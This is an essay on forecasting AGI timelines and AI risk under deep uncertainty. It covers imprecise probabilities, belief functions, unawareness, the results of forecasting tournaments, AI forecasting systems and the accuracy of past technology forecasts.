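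A person could avoid the loss by betting as if the probability of rain were the middle of their range, here 45%, which makes a ticket that pays $100 if it rains worth exactly $45. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to fix an exact probability, it would be odd for it to fix an exact price. A second proposal is that refusing the bet against rain could narrow the person's range to between 60% and 80%, so that they then accept the bet on rain. But in that case putting on a rain poncho would also have to make a person more confident of rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. The last proposal requires a person's choices to fit together as a plan or a sequence. Elga objects that someone who has already refused the bet against rain faces the same choice about the bet on rain as someone who was never offered the first bet. If both care only about money,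 the same choices must be rational for both.

Elga concluded that perfect rationality requires a single probability. This rules out one forecaster having both 9% and 49% as probabilities for the same event, but two reasonable forecasters could still give those different numbers, because Elga does not say that the evidence always picks out one correct number.

Two years later Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that the argument fails against at least one rule for choosing with ranges. This rule compares options by their lowest expected value in the range. A person who follows it can foresee that if they accept the bet against rain, they will also accept the bet on rain, since holding both guarantees $5, and that if they refuse the first, they will refuse the second and get nothing. So they accept both.

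Other philosophers rejected the premise that refusing both bets is irrational. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also point out that the same reasoning would prove that any two goods can be compared. In *Credal Dilemmas*, Moss (2014) goes further and treats people's mixed intuitions about such cases as evidence for imprecise credences.

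The replies seem good enough to justify still using ranges. Elga's case does show that people with ranges should consider connected decisions together, as with the swaps on Ellsberg's urn. An agency with a range of probabilities for some AI milestone could pass up a sure gain if it approved or rejected each precaution separately. It can avoid this by comparing whole plans, without inventing a probability that its evidence doesn't support.

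### When learning widens the range

The rule that solves the problem raised by Elga's bets has an awkward side effect, which Elga mentions. It sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. This can happen because of *dilation*, where learning something turns an exact probability into a range.

The philosopher Roger White's coin puzzle shows how this happens. In a version about AI, a company has tested an unreleased model, and an outsider puts the chance that it passed at 20% to 60%. An employee who knows the result writes the true result on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. The employee covers the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, which lands showing "passed". Before the toss, the outsider put the chance of heads at exactly 50%. Now the coin is showing heads only if the model passed, so the chance of heads is 20% to 60%. If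 the coin had shown "failed", the range would have been 40% to 80%.

The outsider knew before the toss that it would have this effect, whichever way the coin landed. White found this absurd, because if people know they will soon have a particular credence whatever they learn, it seems they should adopt it straight away. In White's original puzzle, the range is 0% to 100% however the coin lands, so the person should apparently have no idea about the chance of heads even before the toss of a fair coin.

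The usual reply is to consider each committee member separately. A member who thinks there is a 60% chance that the model passed moves to 60% for heads if the coin shows "passed" and to 40% if it shows "failed". The two results are equally likely, so the average is the original 50%. Every other member's average also stays at 50%. The result would be irrelevant only to a member who gave the model exactly a 50% chance of passing. In White's version the two final ranges are identical, but the members who think heads likely after one result think it unlikely after the other.

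This makes dilation less mysterious, but it is still a problem. A person with exact probabilities never expects free information to make their decisions worse, but people with ranges can lose this guarantee because of dilation. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele explore whether a different rule for updating, or a limit on which sets of probabilities are reasonable, would avoid the problem.

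The width of a forecast's range does not measure how much evidence the forecast is based on. The chance of heads was exact at first because the coin was symmetrical, and it widened into a range as evidence came in. Someone who hears two reliable witnesses contradict each other can also have plenty of evidence and a wide range. A forecaster whose range for AGI widens after a surprising result may have understood the result correctly.

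### Separating evidence from ignorance

Another approach reports the evidence for a statement, the evidence against it and the amount of ignorance as separate numbers. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, recommends this approach. The brief is about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but the approach would work for any yes-or-no question. The method uses *belief functions*, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

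Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. Somebody has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and wants to know about the next roll.

- The *belief* in a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star.
- The *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because only two sides certainly do not have one.
- The *probability* of a star is 1/3, because one of the three sides seen so far has a star.

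The gap between belief and plausibility, here 3/6, is the ignorance. Lohn writes the evidence for, the evidence against and the ignorance as a triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The three parts always add up to one. Ordinary probability has no separate term for ignorance, so it has to count everything that isn't support for a star as evidence against it.

Triplets show differences that a single probability hides. One group of people concerned about AI gave a 25% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Lohn shows that this could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], where an expert knows everything relevant and thinks extinction fairly implausible, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where an expert has almost no evidence either way. In the second case, belief in extinction is only 0.1%, but its plausibility is 99.7%. A policymaker would probably want to respond to the two cases differently, for instance by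 funding research in the second.

Both triplets give 25% because Lohn calculates the probability as the evidence for divided by the total evidence for and against, which leaves out the ignorance. For the die, this assumes that the unseen sides have stars as often as the sides already seen. If each unseen side had an even chance of a star instead, the probability would be 42%. If somebody had seen only one side, and it had a star, the formula would give 100%. Getting a single probability from a triplet therefore still requires deciding how to turn ignorance into a number.

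It is also unclear how experts would produce the triplets. Lohn suggests asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against an outcome. One can count the sides of a die, but evidence about AGI has no natural unit, so an expert who answers "0.001" may be guessing as much as one who answers "25%". Lohn admits that both kinds of estimate are attempts "to quantify the unknowable", and that people have had more practice at estimating probabilities. Analysts could try to build the triplet from an expert's existing number, but 20% might become [0.2, 0, 0.8] or [0.2, 0.8, 0]. They could also discount the expert's opinion by treating the expert as, say, 30% reliable, which turns [0.2, 0.8, 0] into [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], but they would still need to justify the 30%.

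Combining experts' judgments requires further choices. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The table shows Lohn's results for different interpretations of those two statements.

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
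| The rest is evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| The rest is evidence against, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, at 30% reliability | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same, and the experts share their evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules both multiply the experts' numbers together, but they treat contradictions differently. Suppose one expert assigns 0.15 to an outcome, another assigns 0.2, and both count the rest as evidence against it. The contradiction between them is then 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards this and scales up what remains, so their joint support for the outcome rises from 0.03 to 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the 0.29 as ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts' evidence is independent, which is rarely true of AI experts who read the same papers and use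 the same models. Logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, is meant for experts who share their evidence.

Lohn concedes that combination rules can produce paradoxes. In an AGI version of a famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one forecaster is 99% sure that AGI will come in the 2030s, and another is 99% sure that it will come in the 2090s. Both give the remaining 1% to the 2050s. Dempster's rule discards everything on which they disagree, so the combined forecast gives a 100% chance to the 2050s, which both thought very unlikely. Yager's rule leaves almost total ignorance, which seems a much better description.

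The method is therefore better for asking experts what they mean than for calculating an answer. Lohn points out that two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could have the same belief in a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Nobody can tell from the probabilities alone whether this is so. In the case that prompted the example, the groups' stated reasons suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

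### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Unawareness means not having thought of a possibility, so that it is missing from the list to which a person assigns probabilities, ranges or triplets. It differs from the uncertainty of somebody who has seen only three sides of a die, who doesn't know what is on the other sides but knows what they are trying to find out.

Suppose someone in 1823 had to say which science would be advancing fastest in 2023. They could have listed chemistry, astronomy and geology, with sensible reasons for each, but not computer science or molecular biology, because nobody had the concepts. Following the news closely would not have helped much. The British government began paying Charles Babbage to build a calculating engine that year, but a well-informed person would most likely have considered this mathematics. Giving chemistry a probability range of 20% to 60% would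 have been no better than giving it a single number, since both leave out the fields that mattered.

Forecasters can guard against overlooked answers by adding "something else" to the list. This keeps them from dividing the full 100% among the answers they happened to think of, and a tournament can score "something else" like any other answer. They can also use past misses to estimate its probability. If a forecaster's lists omitted the true answer on 15 of 100 similar questions, 15% is a reasonable starting point.

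However, the forecaster knows nothing about what is in the category. They cannot say how likely new evidence would be under a possibility they have not imagined, so they cannot revise its probability properly. They also cannot say how good or bad the outcome would be. Someone in 1823 might wisely have given "something else" a probability of 40%, but would have had no idea whether to build laboratories or train mathematicians.

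Discovering a new possibility can also change the probabilities of the old ones. One proposal in economics is that people who become aware of a new possibility should give it some probability but keep the ratios between their existing probabilities the same. If they thought one old possibility was twice as likely as another, they should still think so. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that this is not generally right, because a new possibility may be a reason to reinterpret old evidence.

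This can easily happen in AI forecasting. Take the person who raised their probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.6% to 49% because of recent progress. Suppose that much of this progress consisted of high test scores, and they then realize for the first time that the test questions might have leaked into the models' training data. They may decide that the scores are only twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't, and lower their forecast to 9%. Their list of outcomes was complete from the start, since AGI either arrives by 2036 or doesn't, so a "something else" category would have been empty. Unawareness can affect the forecast for a yes-or-no question even when the list of answers is complete, because it can affect the forecaster's reasons.

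Steele and Stefánsson's larger puzzle is that people cannot foresee what they will become aware of, yet they seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. A forecaster can reasonably expect more surprises about AI in thirty years than about next month's weather. These surprises could bring AGI closer, as an unforeseen method might, or push it further away. Knowing that some will come is therefore a reason to be less confident in a forecast, but not to move it in either direction.

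People on different sides of AI debates misunderstand each other partly because they disagree about whether every uncertainty can be expressed as a credence. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that this disagreement is why people worried about AI risk often make claims that others think their methods can't justify. Someone who thinks the important concepts may be missing will hear "a 30% chance" as a claim to knowledge that nobody has, when the speaker may have meant only to summarize current opinion. Ngo recommended making claims that people can assess whatever their view of uncertainty.

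### Where the endpoints come from

If choosing 31% over 32% is arbitrary, choosing a range of 10% to 80% over 11% to 79% may seem even more arbitrary, since it requires two such choices. Elga notes a suggestion that the boundaries themselves should be vague. Vague boundaries probably better reflect how people think, but anyone who writes down a range still has to choose two numbers.

Giving a range does move the arbitrariness to the endpoints, but it may do less damage there. Take the agency that should prepare for an AI milestone if its probability exceeds 10%. A forecaster whose evidence is compatible with anything from 5% to 40% might arbitrarily pick 8% or 12%, and that choice would determine whether the agency prepares. If the forecaster gives the range instead, the agency learns that the evidence does not settle the matter, and it would learn the same from a range of 4% to 45%. The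 exact endpoint matters a lot only when it falls close to a threshold. The agency would have a clear case for preparing if the range began at 11%, but not if it began at 9%.

A forecaster can also give a reason for each endpoint. Davidson's figures of 1% and 18% for AGI by 2036 came from cautious and aggressive choices that readers could inspect and dispute. The choices were still Davidson's, and the range did not cover models outside the family Davidson had considered, but a reader who thinks the upper figure should be 40% can tell which assumption to challenge.

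Trying to remove the remaining arbitrariness tends to bring back the problems of a single number. One could take the middle of the range, but, as with the iron cubes, where the middle falls depends on how one describes the question. One could instead take a weighted average across the members of Joyce's committee, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

A more serious problem is that ranges are hard to score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities, which means that no rule always makes the honest range the uniquely best report. If a tournament gives each range the Brier score of whichever number in it turns out best, a forecaster who always says "0% to 100%" gets a perfect score. If it uses whichever number turns out worst, forecasters never do better with a range than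 with a single number from inside it, so they have no reason to report a range.

Ranges may still improve forecasts indirectly. Lyon (2017) interprets them as vague credences and presents data supporting a way to make a group's pooled credences more accurate. But the accuracy of a pooled credence is measured on a single number, so forecasters who want a track record have to commit to a number on each question, even if they also publish a range and think it is the more honest answer.

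## What forecasting experiments show about skill, precision and distance in time

Psychologists have been collecting and scoring numerical forecasts since the 1980s. Most of their questions concerned politics or economics and had answers within a few years, so the results don't test AGI forecasts directly. They can still show whether some people are reliably better than others at estimating probabilities, and how well that ability holds up when the events are further in the future.

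### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the first large study, *Expert Political Judgment*, in 2005. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he had gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. An expert typically divided ten points among three outcomes. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* gives the example of a government losing, retaining or strengthening its position at the next election.

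Tetlock's experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. People often cite the study as proof that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the test was harsh, because the questions were hard and the fixed answers helped the chimpanzees by ruling out absurd choices, such as a million per cent growth in GDP. Collins thinks simple extrapolation is a fairer comparison, but the experts did poorly against that too.

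They also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part, and there were no public winners or losers. The study therefore measured how well professionals usually forecast, and people may forecast much better when they train, compete and see their scores.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a forecasting tournament in which five research programmes competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. By 2013 they had answered more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. This method outperformed the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%,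 and the other programmes by 40%.

The project randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions to measure what improved accuracy. Training people to avoid common biases improved it by about 10%, as did having them work in teams or prediction markets instead of alone. Better statistical methods for combining forecasts added another 35% over a simple average, partly by moving the group's probability closer to 0% or 100%. That adjustment makes sense when people have different evidence for the same conclusion, because the group then knows more than any member and can be more confident than their average. The case for it is weaker with AI experts who have all read the same papers.

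Each year the project also put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row. Luck alone is a poor explanation, because lucky forecasters' scores should have slipped back towards the average the following year. Some of the sustained accuracy may be due to working with other top forecasters and being called superforecasters.

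Accounts differ on how far ahead superforecasters can predict events. According to the Hindustan Times's account of the 2015 finding, they could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a comparison of 300 days with 100, and Tetlock's slides in Nomura's *How much better can we get* compare 400 days with 150. The figures may come from different years or measures. All three accounts describe a big advantage, but none covers forecasts made much more than a year ahead.

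The advantage may also depend on the subject. AI Impacts points out that information about the weather stays useful for only days, while information about the climate stays useful for decades.

### How much precision is worth

Researchers could use the project's records to test the old complaint that nobody can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance in something as complicated as world politics. If that is right, the last digits of a forecast are noise, and rounding them off should not make it less accurate. Rounding could even improve accuracy by tempering overconfident forecasts.

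*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyzes 888,328 of the project's forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions. It divides the scale from 0% to 100% into a few equal bins, replaces each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and calculates how much worse the Brier scores become. Two bins roughly match phrases such as "we judge", three match low, moderate and high confidence, and seven match a fuller list of verbal expressions.

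| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Loss with 7 bins | Loss with 3 bins | Loss with 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40% | 236% | 562% |
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% | 12% | 31% |

The superforecasters' losses from rounding look large partly because their original errors were tiny. Somebody who gives an event a 2% chance has a Brier score of 0.0004 if it doesn't happen. Rounding to two bins turns the 2% into 25% and raises the score to 0.0625, which is over 150 times worse, although the forecast is still on the correct side of 50%. The median loss for superforecasters was smaller, at 142% with two bins and 10% with seven.

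Precision mattered most near the ends of the scale. Rounding to seven bins made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average for forecasts in the lowest and highest bins, but only 1.8% worse for forecasts close to 50%. Among forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score, probably because many people were overconfident there.

So numerical forecasts do preserve information that broad categories lose, but their useful precision is limited. Using a deliberately cautious test, Friedman and colleagues found that the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 levels of probability, or steps of roughly nine percentage points. Much finer steps would be hard to test. Rounding a calibrated forecast raises its expected squared error by the square of the change, so rounding by ten percentage points adds 0.01 and rounding by one point adds only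 0.0001, which is too small to detect with any realistic number of questions. The choice between 30% and 50% can therefore be meaningful, even though the choice between 31% and 32% is largely arbitrary.

This applies to questions that settle quickly. On average, people made these forecasts 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data what precision is worth for forecasts several years ahead. A superforecaster's ability to tell 20% from 30% on next quarter's oil price is at best weak evidence that anyone can make the same distinction for AGI by 2040.

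### Forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence on long horizons comes from a side project in Tetlock's early work. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists how likely certain changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

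One set of questions was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test. The other, which Tetlock asked only in 1997, was about which countries' borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers chose these topics to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of success, because they change slowly and have fairly well-known causes. They compared the forecasts with two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that always gave the true frequency of change for the period, a figure nobody could have known in advance.

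| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions | 9 of 40 questions |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score from always giving the overall frequency | About 0.08 | About 0.13 |

Specialists and generalists both beat the frequency rule on borders, but specialists did no better than generalists. On nuclear weapons, specialists beat the generalists and both simple rules, by wide margins at 10 and 25 years. Most of their advantage was in discrimination, since both groups were well calibrated. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring nuclear weapons and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India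 and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

Errors on borders also grew about two and a half times as fast as forecasts reached further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than what makes a country break up. Forecasts about AI probably include both kinds of question. The supply of computing power depends on factories and data centres that take years to build and are hard to hide. The question of when AI will match people at most cognitive work looks more like the border questions, because experts dispute the causes it depends on.

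The evidence is thin, however. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The statistical tests for nuclear weapons used 126 combinations of country and period, but India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every change, so a forecaster who was right about those three would be credited many times. Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from this evidence.

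The study also checked whether people's answers for different periods were consistent. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in each five-year period, the chance should be 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. The forecasts came closer to this pattern than to simple addition, which would give 100% after 25 years. But most people who started at 10% or more raised their figures too little as the period lengthened. Readers can check a timeline forecast in a similar way, although the chance of AGI need not be the same in every period.

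One last question from 1997 shows how much a good record can depend on luck. The specialists in nuclear proliferation gave a 5% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years and an 11% chance within 25. The other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, their score would have been worse, 0.85 against 0.73. A single outcome can't show which group judged the risk correctly. Both groups gave about 30% for 50 years and 40% for 100 years, so knowing which had scored better would not help anyone choose between their longer forecasts.

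### Rare and distant events

Forecasters in a tournament learn from their scores, and organizers use those scores to learn whom to trust, so both need questions that resolve fairly soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are therefore a poor fit for questions about human extinction. The most important questions may take decades to resolve, by which time it could be too late to act, and those that resolve quickly may have little to do with the danger.

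Karger and colleagues propose linking the two with a tree of conditional questions. In their invented example, forecasters give a 45% chance of annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045 if AI scores above 70% on a certain programming test by 2030, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A question is more useful the further apart these two answers are, and the more forecasters agree on each. The proposed measure divides the gap between the average answers by the typical spread among forecasters. If the spread were ten percentage points, the programming test question would score 3.5. A question about whether the Red Sox win the World Series would score about zero. But this measures only what forecasters expect to be informative. If they share a mistaken theory of how AI affects growth, a useless question could score very well.

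Their other main proposal, *reciprocal scoring*, has a similar weakness. Organizers randomly divide accomplished forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Everyone gets a score within days, even on a question about 2100. In earlier experiments, according to Karger and colleagues, people who predicted one another's forecasts were often as accurate as people who predicted events directly. However, the answers to those questions were known soon afterwards. The proposal acknowledges that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. Under deep uncertainty the teams have no agreed model to rely on, and they could learn to predict each other's opinions about AGI perfectly without knowing when it will arrive.

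Very small probabilities raise additional problems, starting with how to score them. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, penalizes a forecaster by the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. The table compares it with the Brier score for an event that happens.

| Probability given to the event | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
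| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier score gives nearly the same result for forecasts of 1% and 0.1% when the event doesn't happen, although one forecast is ten times the other. Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for this reason, and because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls something impossible that then happens. With either score, it still takes hundreds of settled questions to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, because even if 300 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 5% chance that none of them will happen.

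The format of a question can also change the answer. Participants in Tetlock's long-range study answered in steps of ten percentage points and had to write zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero, and a reader can't tell whether a given zero meant 4% or one in a million. People also tend to give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws their attention to it, and to ignore it otherwise. They may also give a set of outcomes a lower probability than the sum of its parts, like the forecaster whose chances of AGI by 2040 and by 2060 exposed them to a Dutch book. Splitting a remote danger into several scenarios can therefore make it seem more likely.

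One way to reduce these distortions is to fix the probabilities and let forecasters choose the dates. For future studies, Tetlock and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone will ever use a nuclear weapon in combat and, if so, by what dates the probability of this will reach 25%, 50% and 75%. The LEAP forecast of AGI has almost the same form. Forecasters then don't have to choose between 0% and 10%, but this format doesn't show whether their dates are accurate.

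### Discussion without agreement

Discussion might settle disputes that scores can't. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents design a test together and say in advance what results would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried participants were experts on the subject, and most of the unworried ones were superforecasters.

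At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The two groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' own figures implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point on average.

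The same problem appeared in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where specialists and superforecasters debated for four months without either side materially changing the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

People who have already heard the other side's arguments have no reason to move when they hear them again, so stubbornness is only one possible explanation. The participants in the smaller project also agreed much more about the distant future. For a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have been about how quickly AI would change the world, which timeline forecasts also try to estimate. For 2100, their final probabilities differed by a factor of more than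 150. At least one of those probabilities must be a very poor estimate of the risk, and neither scores nor discussion have shown which.

### Machine forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continually updated test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them for the first time on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often concern one-off events. But the institute had last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it had to extrapolate their performance, and many of the margins of error overlapped.

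On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants on the forecasting site Metaculus. Other AIs came second and fifth. As the Hindustan Times points out, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months. In July, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. One such miss doesn't show that the users were badly calibrated.

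AI makes forecasts on unscored questions far cheaper. Astral Codex Ten used one system to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% after five minutes and $8 of computing. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. The three forecasts are reassuringly consistent, but they may share the same error, and nobody can check them until 2040.

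Policymakers often want to know what would happen if they took a particular action, and AI systems still have to show that their forecasting skill extends to such conditional questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions in about 2025, the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. For example, a recession might be more likely if the opposition wins an election, but only because a weak economy helps the opposition win. The institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

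Forecasts about AI itself are a particular worry, because both human and machine superforecasters have tended to underestimate its progress. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing a system to assume AGI is close before asking it about other matters doesn't work, because the system raises all its AI-related estimates without accounting for the implications.

AI systems may offer a way around the long wait for results. Developers already give their systems snapshots of old information, ask what happened next, and score the answers immediately. If somebody could build a capable model with no knowledge of anything after 2000, it could make thousands of 25-year forecasts that people could score today. Keeping later information out of its training data would be difficult, but the forecasts would provide far more evidence about long-range skill than Tetlock's 47 volunteers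 could. This method would help less with AGI, because in any test period that ended before AGI arrived, the forecaster who gave it the lowest probability would score best.

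## How past forecasts of technology turned out

People have been publishing long-range forecasts of technology since at least the 1960s, and the target dates of many have passed. Researchers who checked these forecasts report hit rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as a hit.

### A list from 1967

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of "okay" or better, which counted as accurate. The panel gave some of its best ratings to the business use of computers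 and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of its worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 innovations to happen. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) supports this reading with a shorter list from the same book. Kahn and Wiener called the innovations on that list less likely and would have bet on them at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities of 17% to 83%. They should therefore have given each of the hundred a probability above 83%. A forecaster who gave each of them 90% would have a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. However, Kahn and Wiener also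 wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

Accuracy varied widely by field. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing already had a sustained trend of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, so forecasters could extend it.

Measured accuracy also depends on who judges the forecasts. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, went through the same hundred forecasts and found that 49% had clearly occurred and another 25% were close, so a generous grader could have reported 74%.

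### Whether and when

Later studies used more explicit rules. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A ten-year forecast made in 1990, for example, succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Open Philanthropy later commissioned Mullins, a member of that team, to apply the same rule to forecasts at least ten years long, on subjects such as population and energy as well as technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) took these forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000.

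Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 1990s forecasts of the weapons and equipment armies would have in 2020. They ignored exact dates and asked ten senior US Army technologists whether each technology existed.

| Study | Sample | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating of "okay" or better | About 45% |
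| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the forecast's length either side of the date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead; 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts on several subjects | The same, or within the forecaster's own range of dates | 34% at 10 years; 33% at 11–20 years; 36% beyond 20 |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about 2020 | A tested, commercially available or fielded system anywhere in the world, with partial credit | 76% |

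Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain kind of drone in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a hit, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a miss because the drone came 15 years early and they would allow an error of only seven and a half. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. An AGI timeline is mainly a claim about when, so the lower hit rates are probably the closer comparison.

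But a low hit rate under this rule doesn't show that the forecasters were overconfident. The typical LEAP expert's median year for AGI, if it comes this century, is 2050. That is 24 years from 2026, so AGI would have to arrive between about 2043 and 2057 to count as a hit. Linear interpolation between the published points of the expert's own distribution gives about a 28% chance of that. Someone who made many such forecasts and hit the window 28% of the time would be well calibrated. Few of the old forecasts came with a distribution, so nobody can make this comparison for most of them.

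The two studies also differ on how accuracy changes with forecast length. Accuracy fell steeply after ten years in the earlier sample but stayed flat from ten years to more than twenty in the later one. The allowed margin grows with the length of the forecast, from three years either side at ten years to nine at thirty, which may hide some loss of accuracy. This doesn't explain why long forecasts did so much better in the later study. The later study's wider range of subjects doesn't explain it either, because its technology forecasts alone had a hit rate of 37%. The questions in the two samples probably differed in difficulty, which neither study measured.

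Mullins also compared methods and found that forecasts extending a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, while those made by asking experts succeeded 16% of the time. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and the trend forecasts came from three documents on space technology, city populations and farming, so the gap may reflect the subjects as much as the methods.

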